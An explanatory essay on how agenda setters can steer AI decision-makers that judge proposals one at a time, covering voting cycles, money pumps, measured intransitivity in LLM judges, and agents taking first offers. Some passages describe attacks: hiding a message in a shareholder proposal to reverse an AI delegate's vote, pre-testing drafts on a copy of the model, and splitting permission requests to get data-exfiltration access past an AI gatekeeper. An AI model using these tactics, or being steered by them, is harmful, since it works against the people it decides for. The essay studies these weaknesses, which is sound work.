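# How agenda setters can exploit AI decision-makers that evaluate proposals myopically

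## How a myopic evaluator decides, and what an agenda setter controls

Agenda setting is the choice of which proposals go to a vote, in what order and in what words. Political scientists and economists have studied it for decades, mostly in legislatures, where a committee chair who cannot pass anything alone still has considerable power over what passes. Anyone who picks the proposals that another decision-maker accepts or rejects has the same power, and AI systems have begun to make such decisions. The *agenda setter* is the party that decides which proposals go forward, and how. The *evaluator* is the AI system, person or committee that accepts or rejects each one.

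Suppose an investor leaves shareholder votes to an AI delegate that votes according to the investor's views, which are written in its instructions. One company in the portfolio publishes nothing about safety in its factories, and a group of shareholders proposes an independent audit. The board doesn't want an audit, so it proposes a two-page annual summary and puts that first on the ballot. If the summary passes, the audit never comes to a vote. The delegate holds the deciding vote, and the investor values publishing nothing at 40, the summary at 45 and the audit at 70. The delegate compares the summary with publishing nothing, finds it better and votes yes. The investor gets an outcome worth 45, although voting no would have let the audit, worth 70, come to a vote.

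### The decision rule

Write d for the *default*, which is what stands if the current proposal fails, x for the proposal, and u for the score the evaluator gives each option. *Myopic evaluation* is the following rule:

- accept x exactly when u(x) > u(d);
- after a yes, x becomes the new default; after a no, d stays.

Here, "myopic" means only that the evaluator answers as if no further proposal would follow, because the rule has no term for one. The evaluator may still be an expert on factory safety and score both options perfectly.

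If there is a single evaluator, and u is a fixed score that depends only on the option, then every acceptance raises the score of the default and every rejection leaves it unchanged. The delegate can go from 40 to 45 to 52, but never to 39. An agenda setter can push a single evaluator below its starting point only if one of those assumptions fails, because the evaluator's preferences run in a circle, the value of one proposal depends on which others pass, or a change of wording changes the score. A committee can end up below its starting point even when every member's preferences are consistent.

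### Two voting procedures

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) describes the *amendment procedure*, which starts with an initial default and runs for a limited number of rounds. In each round, the agenda setter makes a proposal, and the group votes between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect.

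In the *successive procedure*, the group votes on the options one at a time. The first option to pass takes effect immediately and ends the voting. If they all fail, the original default stands. The board in the factory case used this procedure.

The choice of procedure matters a lot for a single myopic evaluator with fixed scores. Under the amendment procedure, the delegate could accept the summary, which it scores at 45, and replace it a round later with the audit, which it scores at 70. It therefore ends with the best option anyone puts forward, and the board can stop the audit from winning only by keeping it off the ballot. Under the successive procedure, the delegate ends with the first option that beats the default, so the board can steer it through the order of proposals alone.

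### Majorities that run in a circle

A committee decides by majority vote instead of by the score u. The simplest assumption is *sincere voting*, in which each member votes for whichever of the two options on the ballot they prefer. Each member then applies the myopic rule separately.

Ali and colleagues give a profile of three voters and four policies that shows what can then go wrong. With the letters A to D for the policies, the voters rank them like this:

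| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, voters 2 and 3 prefer C to D, and all three prefer D to A. This is a *majority cycle*, in which the majority preferences form a loop rather than a ranking, even though each voter ranks the options consistently.

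Now let D be the default under the amendment procedure, and suppose the agenda setter wants A. The setter proposes C, which beats D by two votes to one, then B, which beats C by two to one, and then A, which beats B by two to one. Because each winning proposal becomes the new default, the committee adopts A, even though every member prefers D. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that in rich policy spaces, chains like this one can reach any outcome. Under the successive procedure, the same three sincere voters would compare each option with D, so only C could pass, regardless of the order.

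*Sophisticated voting* means voting for the option that leads to the better final outcome, given how the later votes will go. Suppose the setter announces the order C, B, A beforehand. In the second round, the committee votes between B and C. Voter 2 likes B best and A least, but if B wins this round, it will lose to A in the last one, whereas C would beat A. So a sophisticated voter 2 joins voter 3 in voting for C, and the committee ends up with C. In the final round, sincere and sophisticated votes are the same because no later votes remain.

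A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. The profile above has none, since each of the four options loses to another. When a Condorcet winner exists and becomes the default, no proposal can replace it under sincere voting. An agenda setter who dislikes the Condorcet winner therefore has to keep it from becoming the default.

### Two kinds of loss

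The committee that went from D to A ended below its starting point, while the investor with the factory summary gained five points. An auditor who compared the investor's position before and after the meeting would find that gain, and would also find that the delegate answered the question on the ballot correctly. The investor still lost relative to what was attainable, meaning the best result the evaluator could have secured by giving the same agenda setter a different pattern of yes and no answers.

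The last few words of that definition matter. The audit at 70 was attainable because the ballot already listed it and rejecting the summary would have brought it to a vote. If the board could have withdrawn the audit, rejecting the summary might have left the investor with silence at 40, in which case accepting the summary at 45 was the best available reply. The first kind of loss can be found by comparing the final outcome with the starting one. Finding the second requires judging what the agenda setter would have done next, which outsiders often cannot observe, so this loss is likely to go unnoticed.

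### The four levers

An agenda setter's most direct way to influence a decision is to choose which proposals appear. Corporate voting provides current examples. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) records a sharp fall in the number of environmental and social shareholder proposals that reached a ballot in 2025. In the United States, a key factor it cites is new staff guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, which made it easier for companies to exclude such proposals. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), a rule the agency proposed in September, would go further and leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. It would also let companies use the proxies they hold to vote at their own discretion in more cases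 where a proposal comes up at the meeting but was missing from the company's printed materials, though shareholders could opt their shares out. An agenda setter can also choose which requests to combine. The stewardship report criticizes the increasing bundling of several requests into one shareholder proposal, which forces a single yes or no on all of them.

The setter also controls the order of proposals, in one of two ways. With a *fixed agenda*, the setter announces the sequence in advance and keeps to it regardless of which proposals pass. With *real-time agenda control*, the setter chooses each proposal after seeing how the previous votes went. Real-time control gives the setter more flexibility, but Ali and colleagues point out that a setter who can always change course cannot credibly promise to stick to a plan.

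The default is easy to overlook because nobody votes on it. A proposal worth 35 fails against a default worth 40. But if the board can first cut back the existing policy on its own authority, lowering the default to 20, the same proposal passes, and a myopic evaluator counts it as an improvement of 15. When only one vote remains, the default is the *fallback*, meaning it takes effect if the offer fails. The worse the fallback is, the worse an offer the evaluator will accept.

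Finally, an agenda setter can control the wording. In theory, u scores options, but an AI system scores a text describing an option, and the proposer usually writes that text. Hall (2026), in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, reversed a delegate's recommendation on a real shareholder proposal by hiding a message in the proposal.

All four levers work better when the setter can predict how the evaluator will decide. Predicting a human committee's decisions takes experience and gossip. With an AI evaluator, the setter may need only a copy of the same model and some idea of its instructions to test drafts and sequences of proposals before the real vote.

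### Where AI systems already judge proposals

The largest case is in shareholder voting. In *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, published by Reuters on January 7, Saini (2026) cited an internal memo saying that, for its American holdings, the bank would stop using outside proxy advisers, the firms that tell institutional investors how to vote. It would instead rely on Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that gathers and analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Banking Dive quoted the same memo and added that the bank would finish the switch in the first quarter of 2026.

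Proxy IQ, J.P. Morgan Asset Management's AI-driven platform, is an adviser to the evaluator, and how far it acts as the evaluator depends on how often the staff overrule it. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, describe a tool that manages the voting process and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. The firm's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), in force since April, make a human proxy administrator responsible for the votes, together with the stewardship and portfolio teams. Torrenzano (2026), in the Fortune commentary *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, therefore seems to overstate the tool's role in describing a manager of more than $7 trillion that would now rely "solely" on an AI-driven platform. The $7 trillion also includes the bank's wealth management business; the asset management arm oversaw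 about $4.3 trillion at the end of 2025. Still, the number of proposals gives some reason to expect that staff will rely on Proxy IQ's recommendations. In 2025, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the firm voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings worldwide, with a stewardship team of 31. That is more than 3,000 proposals per specialist, although portfolio managers and analysts share the work.

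A class at Stanford's business school went further and let the agents cast the votes in a game. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes how thirty students each voted on ten real shareholder proposals, then trained a personal agent by talking to it about their views. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and two matched perfectly. The agents then entered a mock legislature with a hundred tokens each and voted on the three proposals that had divided the class most. They could make public statements and buy and sell votes, while the students could only watch. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared least about and spent the proceeds on the other two, as a shrewd legislator would, though the instructors say this may have been a fluke. Far more agents bought votes they already had. This was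 one run with a small model and play money, so it is weak evidence about what stronger agents would do. But it does show a gap that better preference data of the usual kind would not fill. The agents could roughly predict how their students would vote on each issue, but had almost no information about what the students would give up on one issue to win another.

*Decision models* are the newest kind of evaluator, and their format comes closest to the myopic rule. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced the first, TypeSafe AI's Jev, on September 14, 2026. Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1 followed within weeks. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decision model reads text and returns a choice among the options it receives, with a probability for each, but writes no text or reasoning. *Jev introduces a new shape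 of LLM* (Willison, 2026) lists the three kinds of question Jev takes: whether a statement is true, which of several options fits best, and where on a scale something falls. Developers mostly use these models as cheap parts of larger systems, to rank items, sort incoming requests or pick an agent's next step. The myopic rule can apply to these tasks even if nobody calls them voting. A program that repeatedly checks whether a new candidate is better than the current option is an evaluator, and whoever supplies the candidates sets its agenda.

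### Why such systems may be myopic

Little of this depends on the model being weak. The myopia can come from the way the surrounding software puts the question.

The simplest way to make a model evaluate myopically is to send it each proposal, with the current default, in a separate call. A language model retains nothing from earlier calls unless the software sends it again. Jev can take many questions about one document in a single call, but Willison notes that it evaluates them in parallel, so its answer to one cannot inform its answer to another. Developers can choose to give a model memory of earlier steps. When Kaltenpoth and colleagues had decision models shop on a website, their software sent each model the history of its actions at every step.

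Memory helps a myopic evaluator less than one might expect. An evaluator that remembers the earlier votes can notice that the committee has moved from D to B and is about to adopt A, which everyone ranks below D. But D is no longer on the ballot, so voters 1 and 3, who still prefer A to B, will pass A if they vote sincerely. A record of past proposals helps an evaluator look ahead only if it uses the record to predict later ones. The Stanford agents received the full session history and the live vote tally every turn, yet paying for votes that were already safe was still widespread.

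An evaluator can also become myopic by following an instruction, often a sensible one. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's guidelines, staff vote on certain items, including executive pay and environmental and social proposals, case by case and "based on the merits of the proposal". For other items the guidelines fix the vote in advance, which the firm considers a protection against conflicts of interest. Judging proposals on their merits keeps votes consistent and easy to check afterwards. But an AI evaluator given the same instruction may well take it literally and only compare x with d.

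People tend not to judge each proposal entirely on its own. In 2025 an activist investor sought four board seats at the oil company Phillips 66. It wanted the company to split off its midstream business (pipelines and storage) and later replace its chief executive. J.P. Morgan Asset Management backed two of the four nominees. It thought those two had the experience the board needed, and that backing only two would avoid signaling support for the split or a new chief executive. A model told to score each nominee alone would have had no way to account for the proposals that might follow.

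## Preference cycles in a single AI evaluator

Under the amendment procedure, a single myopic evaluator with fixed scores never ends with an outcome it scores below its starting point. The same holds without scores if the evaluator's preferences are complete (it can compare any two options) and transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z). Its ranking must also stay the same in every round, and each option must describe a whole outcome, including the price and every proposal that has already passed.

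To prove this, let d₀ be the initial default and dₜ the default after round t. In each round, the evaluator either rejects the proposal, so dₜ = dₜ₋₁, or accepts it, which means it prefers dₜ to dₜ₋₁. If it rejects every proposal, it ends at d₀. Otherwise, it prefers each default it accepts to the one before, so by transitivity it prefers the final default to d₀.

This holds for any number of rounds, even against a setter who knows the evaluator's whole ranking. Completeness matters when the software requires a yes or no answer about two options that the evaluator can't compare. If the evaluator then chooses at random, it can move from A to an incomparable B, and from B to a slightly worse version of A.

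A similar argument limits what the setter can charge. Let w(x) be the worth of option x in dollars. The evaluator pays a fee to move from d to x only if w(x) − w(d) is larger than the fee. Over a series of moves, the intermediate terms in these differences cancel, so the fees total less than w(last) − w(first). If the evaluator ends where it began, that difference is zero, so the fees cannot all be positive.

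However, the guarantee concerns only the starting point. Suppose a company uses an AI evaluator to decide whether to accept changes that its cloud-computing provider proposes to their contract. The evaluator scores the current contract at 40, and the provider earns $3,000 a month from it. The provider could offer a contract that scores 41 and earns it $5,000, or one that scores 90 and earns it $3,500. It proposes the first, the evaluator accepts, and the provider proposes nothing more. The evaluator has gained one point out of a possible 50. If the evaluator had always refused the first contract, the provider would have earned more by offering the second than by keeping the current one.

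A longer agenda wouldn't have helped the provider. Any contract the provider could reach in several steps scores above 40, so that contract would also have passed in a single vote against the current one.

### The money pump

Suppose the evaluator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay 1 each time to swap the option it likes less for the one it likes more. It starts with A.

| Offer | Why the evaluator accepts | Holds afterwards | Total paid |
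|---|---|---|---|
| C for A, plus 1 | It prefers C to A | C | 1 |
| B for C, plus 1 | It prefers B to C | B | 2 |
| A for B, plus 1 | It prefers A to B | A | 3 |

After three swaps the evaluator holds what it began with, minus 3, and the setter can start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz cites a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes for the view that money pumps show cyclic preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a dean who swaps a new professor's contract three times, collects $20 each time, and hands back the original. The professor loses money because of what Gustafsson calls myopic choice, the counterpart of myopic evaluation.

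The setter can exploit the cycle without collecting money. Let A⁻ be a version of A that is slightly worse in one respect but otherwise identical. The evaluator would reject A⁻ in a direct vote against A. But if it prefers A to B by some margin, it still prefers A⁻ to B when the difference between A and A⁻ is small enough. Starting from A, the setter proposes C, then B, then A⁻, and all three pass. The evaluator ends up with a worse option than it started with, much as a committee with a majority cycle can.

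The main reply is that an agent who foresees the pump can avoid it. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who wrote in 1986 that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders". Gustafsson shows how with *backward induction*, which means predicting the last choice first and reasoning back to the present. At the last offer, the agent would hold B and accept A⁻. So when it holds C, accepting B would lead to A⁻, and it refuses because it prefers C to A⁻. Knowing that it will keep C, it accepts the first swap, from A to C, and stops there.

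Rabinowicz discovered in 1997 that a persistent setter can defeat this reply. In Gustafsson's version, the setter repeats any offer the agent refuses, making at most three offers in total. If the agent refuses to swap C for B at the second offer, the setter offers B again in the last round and the agent accepts. Refusing therefore leads to B, while accepting leads to A⁻, which the agent prefers. Refusing the first offer would also lead to B. So the agent accepts all three swaps, even though it foresees ending up with A⁻.

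*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) later presented another pump of this kind. Gustafsson's book describes an "upfront" pump that uses the successive procedure: the setter offers A⁻, then B, then C, and the first acceptance ends the game. An agent with foresight knows that it would take C over A at the end, and so would take B over C before that. Its first choice is therefore effectively between A⁻ and B, and it takes A⁻. A myopic evaluator does better here because it compares each option with A, so it rejects A⁻ and B and accepts C.

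Gustafsson concludes from the money pumps that cyclic preferences are irrational, while Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable is enough to show it. Whoever is right, an exploitable evaluator is a problem for anyone who deploys it. Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because an agent can lose to a better-informed opponent without being irrational. Real agenda setters don't have to disclose the set-up to the evaluator.

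### How one evaluator comes to have a cycle

Reasonable instructions can give an evaluator cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz shows how this happens when an agent compares options in pairs on several criteria. Suppose an evaluator chooses whichever of two suppliers is better on most of three criteria. From best to worst, the suppliers rank A, B, C on price; B, C, A on security; and C, A, B on customer support. Then A beats B on price and support, B beats C on price and security, and C beats A on security and support. This is a majority voting cycle with criteria in place of voters. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a paper on training models toward several objectives at once, cites the psychologist Amos Tversky for the view that combining several objectives into one measure is among the most common causes of intransitivity.

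Cycles can also come from differences too small to notice. In an example that Rabinowicz discusses, people cross a lawn to save time. One more crossing never visibly harms the grass, so each crossing seems worthwhile, yet the ruined lawn is worse than the untouched one. An AI evaluator behaves the same way if it is instructed to ignore immaterial changes in safety and then decide on cost. Suppose a factory proposes cutting its yearly inspections from 100 to 99, then to 98, and so on, saving $1,000 each time. The evaluator approves fifty such proposals in a row, though it would have rejected a single proposal to go from 100 to 50. Scoring each plan separately on a fixed safety scale, and using cost only to break ties, would prevent the cycle. If 50 inspections score lower than 100, at least one of the cuts between them must lower the score, and the evaluator would reject that cut.

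### How often AI judges produce cycles

Most of the measurements come from AI judges, which are language models that compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a standard collection of instructions. For each set of three models, they had the judge compare the models' answers in pairs and counted the instructions on which its preferences were not transitive. The judge saw every pair in both orders, which reduces the effect of position.

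With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the rate of loops was about 4% when the three models clearly differed in quality and 8.45% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo it was 21% to 23% throughout. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a loop 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are loops. GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than that, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the models' answers apart.

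These inconsistencies affect rankings. AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed baseline model, which acts much like a default. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another, the order of the ranking depended on which model served as the baseline. Whoever picks the baseline can therefore influence the ranking somewhat without changing the answers or the judge. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, they found no outright cycle between models, but the sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent. They propose comparing every model with every other.

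Some published rates are far higher because they measure something different. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that lie on some loop of preferences and ties. A single reversed preference can make that share high. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, all seven lie on a loop. Filtering inconsistent comparisons out of an evaluator's training data lowered the share from 64.28% to 50.50%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers, measures loops of three and reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

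Loops are most common when the options are nearly equal, a pattern that *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) traces to the older theory of voting. This limits the damage from any one loop, because options that an evaluator can barely tell apart usually have similar value to it. The total damage is less limited, because the setter chooses the options and may be able to repeat the loop many times.

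### True cycles and random inconsistency

A loop in three recorded answers doesn't prove that the evaluator has cyclic preferences. Suppose it ranks A above B above C, and its answers match that ranking 90% of the time. Three comparisons will still form a loop 9% of the time, which is more than GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate. Its preferences are truly cyclic only if it chooses A over B more than half the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. *Weak stochastic transitivity* is the condition that rules out such cycles.

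An agenda setter can also exploit random errors by repeating a bad proposal until it passes. If the evaluator mistakenly accepts A⁻ over A one time in ten, seven attempts give the setter a better than even chance and 22 attempts give it a 90% chance. The setter stops once A⁻ is the default. The proof above does not apply here because the evaluator's answers vary, even though its underlying ranking is transitive. Taking the majority answer from many repeated queries protects against this, but does not remove a true cycle.

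Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested whether models' choices were truly intransitive or just noisy. They gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models pairs of gambles from experiments on people, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 against an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They used five sets of gambles, six ways of writing them and ten random seeds, and collected 60,000 choices. They then checked the choices against weak stochastic transitivity and against a model in which the chooser draws one of several consistent rankings each time. Of 600 such checks, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, only one of them of weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The results are reassuring for simple gambles, but the models are old, and options described by two numbers are easier to rank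 than a page of policy text.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in every possible pairing, on four tasks that ranged from jokes and moral dilemmas to city populations. In nearly every case, random error around a single ranking could not explain the answers. They tested for *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it picks A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. A model can fail this test without having a cycle, but some failures did form cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

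Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking did. If that is right, taking the majority vote over repeated answers can make preference cycles more frequent. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings with equal probability each time it answers: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. A single answer favors A over B with probability two thirds, and likewise B over C and C over A. With a hundred answers per comparison, the majority almost always favors A over B, B over C, and C over A, which forms a cycle.

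The newest test is in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026). Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, for all 21 pairings of seven principles such as fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity and in both orders. The choice probabilities were read from each model's first output token, which removes sampling noise. Of the 60 resulting sets of answers, 36 fit a single ranking and 24 did not. Only about 1 in 400 sets of random answers would fit a single ranking, so the models' answers were far from arbitrary. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking.

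Still, in 26 of 30 cases, showing the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking or the places where it was inconsistent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets of answers. An agenda setter doesn't need that average. It needs only the evaluator's answer to one text in one order, and can search for a version that suits it.

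### Coherent about content, sensitive to labels

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster separate an evaluator's understanding of the options from its response to how they are presented. They asked twelve models, none with extended reasoning, to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model answered with a single letter. To test transitivity, they presented three portfolios in separate pairs and checked whether the third choice was consistent with the first two. They showed each pair twice with the labels swapped and used the difference to cancel out any advantage from position.

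Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, all twelve models favored it. Four, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had perfect transitivity scores of 1.000. Seven others scored between 0.957 and 0.994, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

The models' responses to the menu were much less orderly. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, a model with no bias between labels would have split its choices evenly and scored 1. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1, meaning each nearly always picked one letter. Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others on return and risk. Adding it should not have changed the relative odds of choosing between the original two, which would again score 1. The scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

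Buchanan and Foster point out that picking a favorite letter does no harm when both letters stand for the same portfolio, and that label effects change the choice only near indifference. But a setter can create near indifference by offering proposals only slightly worse than the default. Suppose the software always lists the proposal first, and being first is worth 3 points. A proposal worth 48 beats a default worth 50 and becomes the new default, which then loses to a proposal worth 46, and so the default gets a little worse each round. The high transitivity scores do not rule this out, because they measure the models' choices after the correction for position.

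Buchanan and Foster warn that a money pump could harm people who delegate choices to a model, but they do not run one. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closer, using beliefs instead of preferences. It treats the probabilities that a model assigns to statements as prices for bets, and looks for combinations of bets that make money whichever statements are true. For models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, prices within one question format were close to coherent, but betting across formats, or on a statement and its negation, guaranteed a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

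None of these tests covers the frontier models of late 2026. The newest proprietary models tested include GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and both had to answer without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning first would make choices more transitive. The one-token tests most closely resemble how decision models are used, because those models write no reasoning, but none of the studies includes a decision model.

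## Proposals judged separately when their values depend on one another

The proof that a consistent evaluator never ends below its starting point assumed that every option describes a whole outcome, including the proposals that have already passed. Ordinary requests describe only part of the outcome. For example, a request to buy software leaves out the similar requests that other departments sent the same morning. An evaluator that scores such requests one at a time can lose badly even if its preferences over whole outcomes contain no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves a person poorly though each looks fine by itself.

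### Good alone, bad together

Suppose a town asks an AI evaluator to rule on two building projects, a library and a theatre. The town values building neither at 0, either one alone at 2, and both at −3, because building both would create more debt than it can service. If the software sends each project in a separate call and compares it with building neither, the evaluator correctly scores each at 2 and approves both. The town ends up with an outcome it values at −3.

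The *interaction* between the projects measures the error:

I = u(both) − u(library) − u(theatre) + u(neither) = −3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −7

The separate scores add up to 4, but the true value is −3 because the interaction I is −7. Once the library has passed, the theatre adds 2 + I, so the evaluator should still approve it if I is above −2. Preferences are *separable* when the better answer on each proposal does not depend on what happens to the others. At I = −7 they are not separable, because the theatre is worth having only if the library fails.

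Updating the default after each acceptance prevents the worst result. Once the library is approved, the default is worth 2, and the evaluator rejects the theatre because it would lower that value to −3. But the order of proposals then determines which project is approved. If the theatre alone were worth 6 to the town, an agenda setter who prefers the library could propose the library first and leave the town with 2, provided nobody can propose replacing the library with the theatre.

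Updating doesn't help when projects need each other. Suppose a bridge and its access road are worth −1 each if built alone and 5 if built together. The evaluator rejects whichever comes first, then rejects the other because it would then be built alone. A setter who wants neither can therefore defeat the plan by splitting it. Only a vote on the package would let this plan pass, though J.P. Morgan Asset Management's complaint about bundled shareholder proposals has some merit.

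The same thing can happen when an AI gatekeeper grants permissions to software. Permission to read customer records and permission to access the internet are each fairly harmless alone, but a program with both can send the records to an outsider. Someone who wants to steal the records therefore has good reason to request the two permissions separately.

### Separate votes in referendums

Voters who decide several ballot measures on the same day face the same problem as the evaluator, since they must vote on each measure without knowing the result of the others. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker describe a voter who would welcome either of two bond issues but fears that passing both would damage the state's credit rating. This voter ranks the outcomes in the same order as the town does, and the worst outcome is that both measures pass.

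The four possible outcomes of two measures can be ranked in 24 ways. Only eight of these rankings are separable, meaning the voter can decide on each measure without considering the outcome of the other. With three measures, 384 of the 40,320 possible rankings are separable, which is less than 1%. These counts treat all rankings as equally likely, which real preferences surely aren't, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem arises. They do show that separability is a demanding condition.

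Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, give an example in which five voters decide whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Pool only | Court only | Neither | Both |
| 3 and 4 | Court only | Pool only | Neither | Both |
| 5 | Both | Pool only | Court only | Neither |

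If all five vote only for the measures in their favorite outcome, each measure passes by three votes to two. The town then builds both, the outcome four of the five voters like least. Myopic voters would pass both measures unanimously, because all five prefer either the pool or the court alone to nothing.

Suppose instead that the town votes on the pool first and announces the result. Myopic voters approve the pool and then reject the court by four to one. The outcome is the pool alone, which is the Condorcet winner. If an agenda setter puts the court first, the court passes and the pool fails, although voters 1, 2 and 5 would rather have had the pool alone. The setter has defeated a Condorcet winner without any majority cycle, by choosing an order in which "pool only" never appears on the ballot.

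Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that separate votes can select a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses to every other in a two-way majority vote, or even an outcome that every voter ranks last. According to Lacy and Niou, voting in sequence prevents both, but Lang and Xia point out that this protection comes from the last vote alone, the only one in which voters know the results of all the others. It therefore matters less as the number of measures grows. In their example with three measures, voters who always vote for the best outcome still possible pass all three, even though every voter would have preferred any outcome in which the first measure failed. Myopic voters would have avoided this because they would have compared the first measure alone with doing nothing and rejected it.

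*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when votes on each measure are counted separately, the winning combination can also be the one with the fewest votes. For example, if three voters each support a different two of three measures, every measure passes by two to one, even though nobody voted for all three.

A milder case occurred in Los Angeles County in 1990, when voters considered three environmental borrowing measures. Majorities of those voting on each measure backed the ones for forests and parks and opposed the one for water projects. Brams and colleagues found that only 5.9% of ballots had that combination, while 25.8% supported all three measures and 25.3% opposed all three. The result wasn't necessarily bad. The ballots recorded no second choices, and Brams and colleagues suspect that almost all voters who supported or opposed all three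 preferred a mixture to the opposite extreme.

### Accepting one proposal can rule out better ones

Proposals can also compete for the same money. Suppose a myopic evaluator has a budget of 10. The first proposal costs 6 and is worth 7, and two later ones cost 5 and are worth 6 each. The evaluator accepts the first because 7 is better than nothing. It has 4 left, which isn't enough for either later proposal, so it ends with 7 when it could have had 12. It would have accepted both of the cheaper proposals if they had come first.

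The evaluator ignores what else the budget could fund. V(b) is the most value that later proposals could add with b left to spend. In this example, V(10) = 12 and V(4) = 0. The evaluator should accept the first proposal only if 7 + V(4) is greater than V(10). Since 7 is less than 12, the evaluator should reject the proposal. The myopic rule leaves V out, so a setter could block both later proposals with a first proposal that costs 6 and is worth only 1.

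V depends on which proposals come next. If the later proposals never arrive, accepting 7 was right. To hold out for them, the decision-maker has to forecast what will be proposed, and the agenda setter may control whether that forecast comes true.

When an evaluator can accept only one proposal, accepting it rules out all the others. Most shopping works this way, and *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI agents handle it in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. An assistant agent acts for each customer, and a service agent acts for each business, which is either a Mexican restaurant or a contractor. The assistant searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives order proposals and pays for one.

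A customer might want crispy flautas from a place with outdoor seating and live music. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price paid. They set the value at twice the average price of the requested items, or at zero if any item or amenity was missing. The assistants had the average price and were instructed to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

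In the test of proposal order, the assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time in the contractor market and the third 13.3% of the time. For most models, a business was 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen if its proposal arrived first.

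The agents could compare options when they saw them together. In a separate test, where search results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The strong preference for the first option appeared when offers arrived one at a time and the agent had to wait for the next. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as settling for the first acceptable offer. The myopic rule would produce the same behavior if the default were no purchase.

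Those selection rates don't measure what customers lost, since a customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of three equally good offers. An experiment that varied the number of search results gives better evidence of harm. When the number rose from three to a hundred, total customer welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. They did not isolate this explanation from others, and most of the models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer lists.

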